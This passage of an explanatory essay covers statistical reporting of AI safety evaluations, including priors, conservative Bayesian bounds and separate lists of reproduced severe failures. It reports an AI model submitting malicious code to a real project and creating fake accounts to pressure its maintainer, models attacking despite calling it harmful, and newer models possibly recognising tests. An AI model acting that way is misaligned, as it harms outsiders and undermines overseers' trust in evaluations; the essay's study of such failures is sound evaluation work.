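where L is again the cost of an unsafe release relative to that of an unnecessary delay. With L at 100, the cutoff is about 1%. File deletion passes if "unsafe" means a rate above 5 per 10,000, because that probability is 0.6%, but fails if it means a rate above 3.

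Severity can matter more than any of these choices. The worst category in the example has a shrunken rate of 10 per 10,000, about eight times the rate for file deletion. If that category is flattery and a lost folder does 50 times as much harm as a flattering answer, file deletion causes about six times as much expected harm. An unweighted average over categories would not show this difference.

### Assuming the worst acceptable prior

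The figure of 0.6% depends on the whole shape of the beta prior, including parts that nobody has good reason to believe. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires evaluators to state only what they agree on. Among the priors that satisfy those statements, it uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues set out the approach in 2011 for safety-critical software, where regulators and developers seldom agree on a full prior.

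Suppose the evaluators agree only that the failure rate has at least a two-thirds chance of being 2 per 10,000 or lower. The beta prior satisfies this, because under it that chance is 68%. The evaluators want to know the chance that the rate exceeds 5 per 10,000.

If the category has no failures in 10,000 conversations, the worst prior puts two-thirds of its probability at exactly 2 per 10,000 and the rest just above 5. Among the rates that the agreement covers, 2 per 10,000 is the one that a clean record supports least. Among the unsafe rates, those just above 5 fit the record best. The probability of a clean record is about e⁻² at the first rate and e⁻⁵ at the second, so the posterior probability of exceeding the limit is

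(1/3 × e⁻⁵)/(2/3 × e⁻² + 1/3 × e⁻⁵) = 2.4%.

The beta prior gives 0.04%, so most of the apparent safety under this prior came from its shape rather than from the statement the evaluators agreed on.

A single failure raises the worst-case probability of exceeding the limit to 100%. A prior can satisfy the agreement by putting two-thirds of its probability on a failure rate of exactly zero and the rest on unsafe rates. A confirmed deletion rules out zero, leaving only the unsafe rates. To get a useful answer, the evaluators must also agree on a minimum rate above zero.

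| What the evaluators accept | Chance of exceeding 5 per 10,000 after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| The whole beta prior | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| Two-thirds chance of at most 2 per 10,000 | 2.4% | 100% |
| The same, and a rate of at least 1 in 100,000 | 2.4% | 16% |
| The same, and a rate of at least 1 in a million | 2.4% | 63% |

The red-team campaigns can help set the minimum rate. If the evaluators agree that at least 1 conversation in 100,000 resembles the red team's scenarios, and that the model deletes files in at least 10% of those, the rate is at least 1 in a million. That still leaves a worst case of 63%.

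Nobody believes the two-spike prior behind this figure, and a developer could fairly object to a delay that depends on it. The method is more useful for testing how much the safety judgment depends on the prior. If a model passes even under the worst prior, the evaluators don't need to agree on the prior's shape. If it passes only under the beta prior, they need either more data or a reason to trust that shape. The method doesn't account for correlated prompts, a bad judge or the wrong distribution of inputs, because it varies only the prior and takes the likelihood as given.

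### Two records side by side

In all these summaries, clean conversations can still dilute a failure. If the evaluators scored another million routine conversations and found no deletions, the pooled estimate would fall from 1.2 per 10,000 to about 1.5 per million, but the input that caused a deletion in half of its reruns would be just as dangerous.

One proposal is to report the pooled rates alongside a separate list of severe failures that testers have reproduced. However low the pooled rates are, a failure stays on the list unless the evaluators trace it to a testing error, or the developer fixes the problem and the fix holds up on the original input and on new variants of it.

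Developers already keep some of this evidence separate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits as separate methods and discusses the limits of each. The two-record proposal also requires an explicit decision on each listed failure, such as fixing it, restricting access or accepting the risk with a written reason.

The obvious objection to listing every successful attack is that any model can be made to fail somewhere. An attack that works once in a million independent tries has a 95% chance of working at least once in three million. The list would never be empty, and its length would depend mostly on the testers' budget. If acceptable and unacceptable models both have long lists, the lists don't help distinguish them.

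Two entry conditions address much of this objection. The failure must be severe on a scale that the evaluators fixed before testing, and testers must have produced it with access that a real user or attacker could plausibly have. Losing a user's documents during an ordinary cleanup task meets both conditions, while a rude reply after three million tries meets neither. Each entry should also give the number of attempts and the rerun rate, so that readers can see how hard the failure was to find.

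A developer could abuse the access condition by calling almost any successful attack unrealistic. It is safer to record the access that testers had than to discard a finding because of it. Some people work with models whose safeguards are off, and a summer 2026 test shows what can happen to them.

### Turning one incident into rates

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs in the July cybersecurity test by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. The whole test had 10 such runs. In the most serious one, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The model's cyber safeguards were off.

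Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated what had caused this attack and how often it would recur, without using the real internet. They started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, using the model's own summary of its earlier work. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue with simulated tools, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

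After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An evaluator who relied on the model's answers would have badly misjudged its behavior.

These rates are conditional on the model already being about to attack. The overall rate is the chance of reaching that point multiplied by the chance of attacking from there. The replays suggest that the second factor was close to 1 for Mythos 5, so such attacks were probably rare in the original test because the model seldom reached that point.

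The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had already failed several times at a cybersecurity task. They measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they recorded the main reason found in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
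| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

This weakens the objection that every model fails somewhere. On the same scenarios, the rates ranged from 0% to 60%, so a failure of this kind can distinguish between models. The eight models average about 14%, which describes none of them well. The two models at 0% also behaved differently. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack, while GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks and mostly held back because of practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse where attacking is easier.

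Newer Claude models have low rates, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of samples, and its successors did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated. A model that believes no real people are involved might attack more readily than it would if it thought the situation was real.

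Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model suspects a simulation. Mythos 5 had described its real target as simulated too. A two-record report would list the incident as one entry, along with the replay and scenario rates and their conditions. The 60% figure doesn't belong in a pooled deployment rate, because few customers run a model through repeated failures at a hacking task with its safeguards off.

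One run of each of 100 scenarios cannot produce a rate of 0.3%, so the results must include repeated runs. With three runs per scenario, a model with no observed attacks would have an upper bound of 1% on its attack rate if the runs were independent, but 3% if all runs of a scenario always gave the same result.

### A best guess without much confidence

For catastrophic harm, there may be no failures to count, and the safety judgment depends on arguments about many kinds of evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent evaluation group, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of such harm as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

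They nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. These positions are compatible because a low best guess does not determine how much probability remains on much worse possibilities. If the methods would miss a higher risk, they provide little evidence that the risk is low, and the low estimate comes mostly from the prior.

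The source of that prior matters for the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the supporting claim that experience with earlier models suggests unknown severe misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. This borrows information from earlier releases. But if the risk has been low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, a more capable successor isn't exchangeable with them, and a long record without catastrophes should count for much less.

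Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Specific cases can evidently change an expert's judgment of an overall claim, which is a good reason to list them separately.

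METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much more access, shows why expected harm and threshold rules need different summaries. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who knew only the first conclusion could easily have assumed that no threshold was in question.

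### What an evaluator should publish

Readers can't redo a pooled estimate without the counts behind it, and developers rarely publish them. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials were correlated. Kaur's template for reporting a clean result asks for the counts and the correlation, along with the trial unit, the number of answers per prompt, the testers' success rates against safe and unsafe reference models, and the losses used to set the evidence threshold. The evaluator should already have almost all of this information.

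Along with the pooled estimate for file deletion, the entry should first give the raw counts, 1 failure in 10,000 conversations and 3 successes in 12 campaigns, and explain how the evaluators chose the category and confirmed the failures. It should then give the prior, Beta(0.5, 2499.5), state that it came from the same 20 categories, and report the shrinkage weight of 0.2. The predictive check gives a 55% chance of at least one failure in 10,000 conversations, so the routine result doesn't conflict with the prior. The same check gives a 3 in 100 million chance of at least 3 successes in 12 campaigns, which explains why the report keeps the campaigns out of the routine estimate.

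The entry should also give the results under other reasonable priors.

| Prior for the routine rate | Shrinkage weight | Mean (per 10,000) | 95% upper bound (per 10,000) | Chance of exceeding 5 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to all 20 categories | 0.20 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 0.6% |
| Fitted without the worst category | 0.32 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 0.3% |
| Beta(2, 9,998), from the opening example | 0.50 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 0.3% |
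| Beta(0.5, 0.5), almost no pooling | 0.0001 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 1.9% |

The means are close, but the differences in the last column matter if an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay. The model passes the 1% cutoff under the first three priors and fails under the fourth. An evaluator who saw this table before choosing a prior could choose one that gave the result they wanted, so evaluators should set the prior, the limit and the relative weight of an unsafe release and a delay before anyone sees the counts. The disagreement is also easy to settle in this case. If about 1,400 more routine conversations contained no deletions, the model would pass under all four priors.

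The reproduced deletion gets its own entry, with how many campaigns it took to find, the rerun results, the access the testers had, and the developer's decision about it. Publishing the exact input could help attackers before a fix is ready. Until then, the evaluator can publish a general description and give the input to an independent tester, who can confirm the failure is real and later check whether the fix works.
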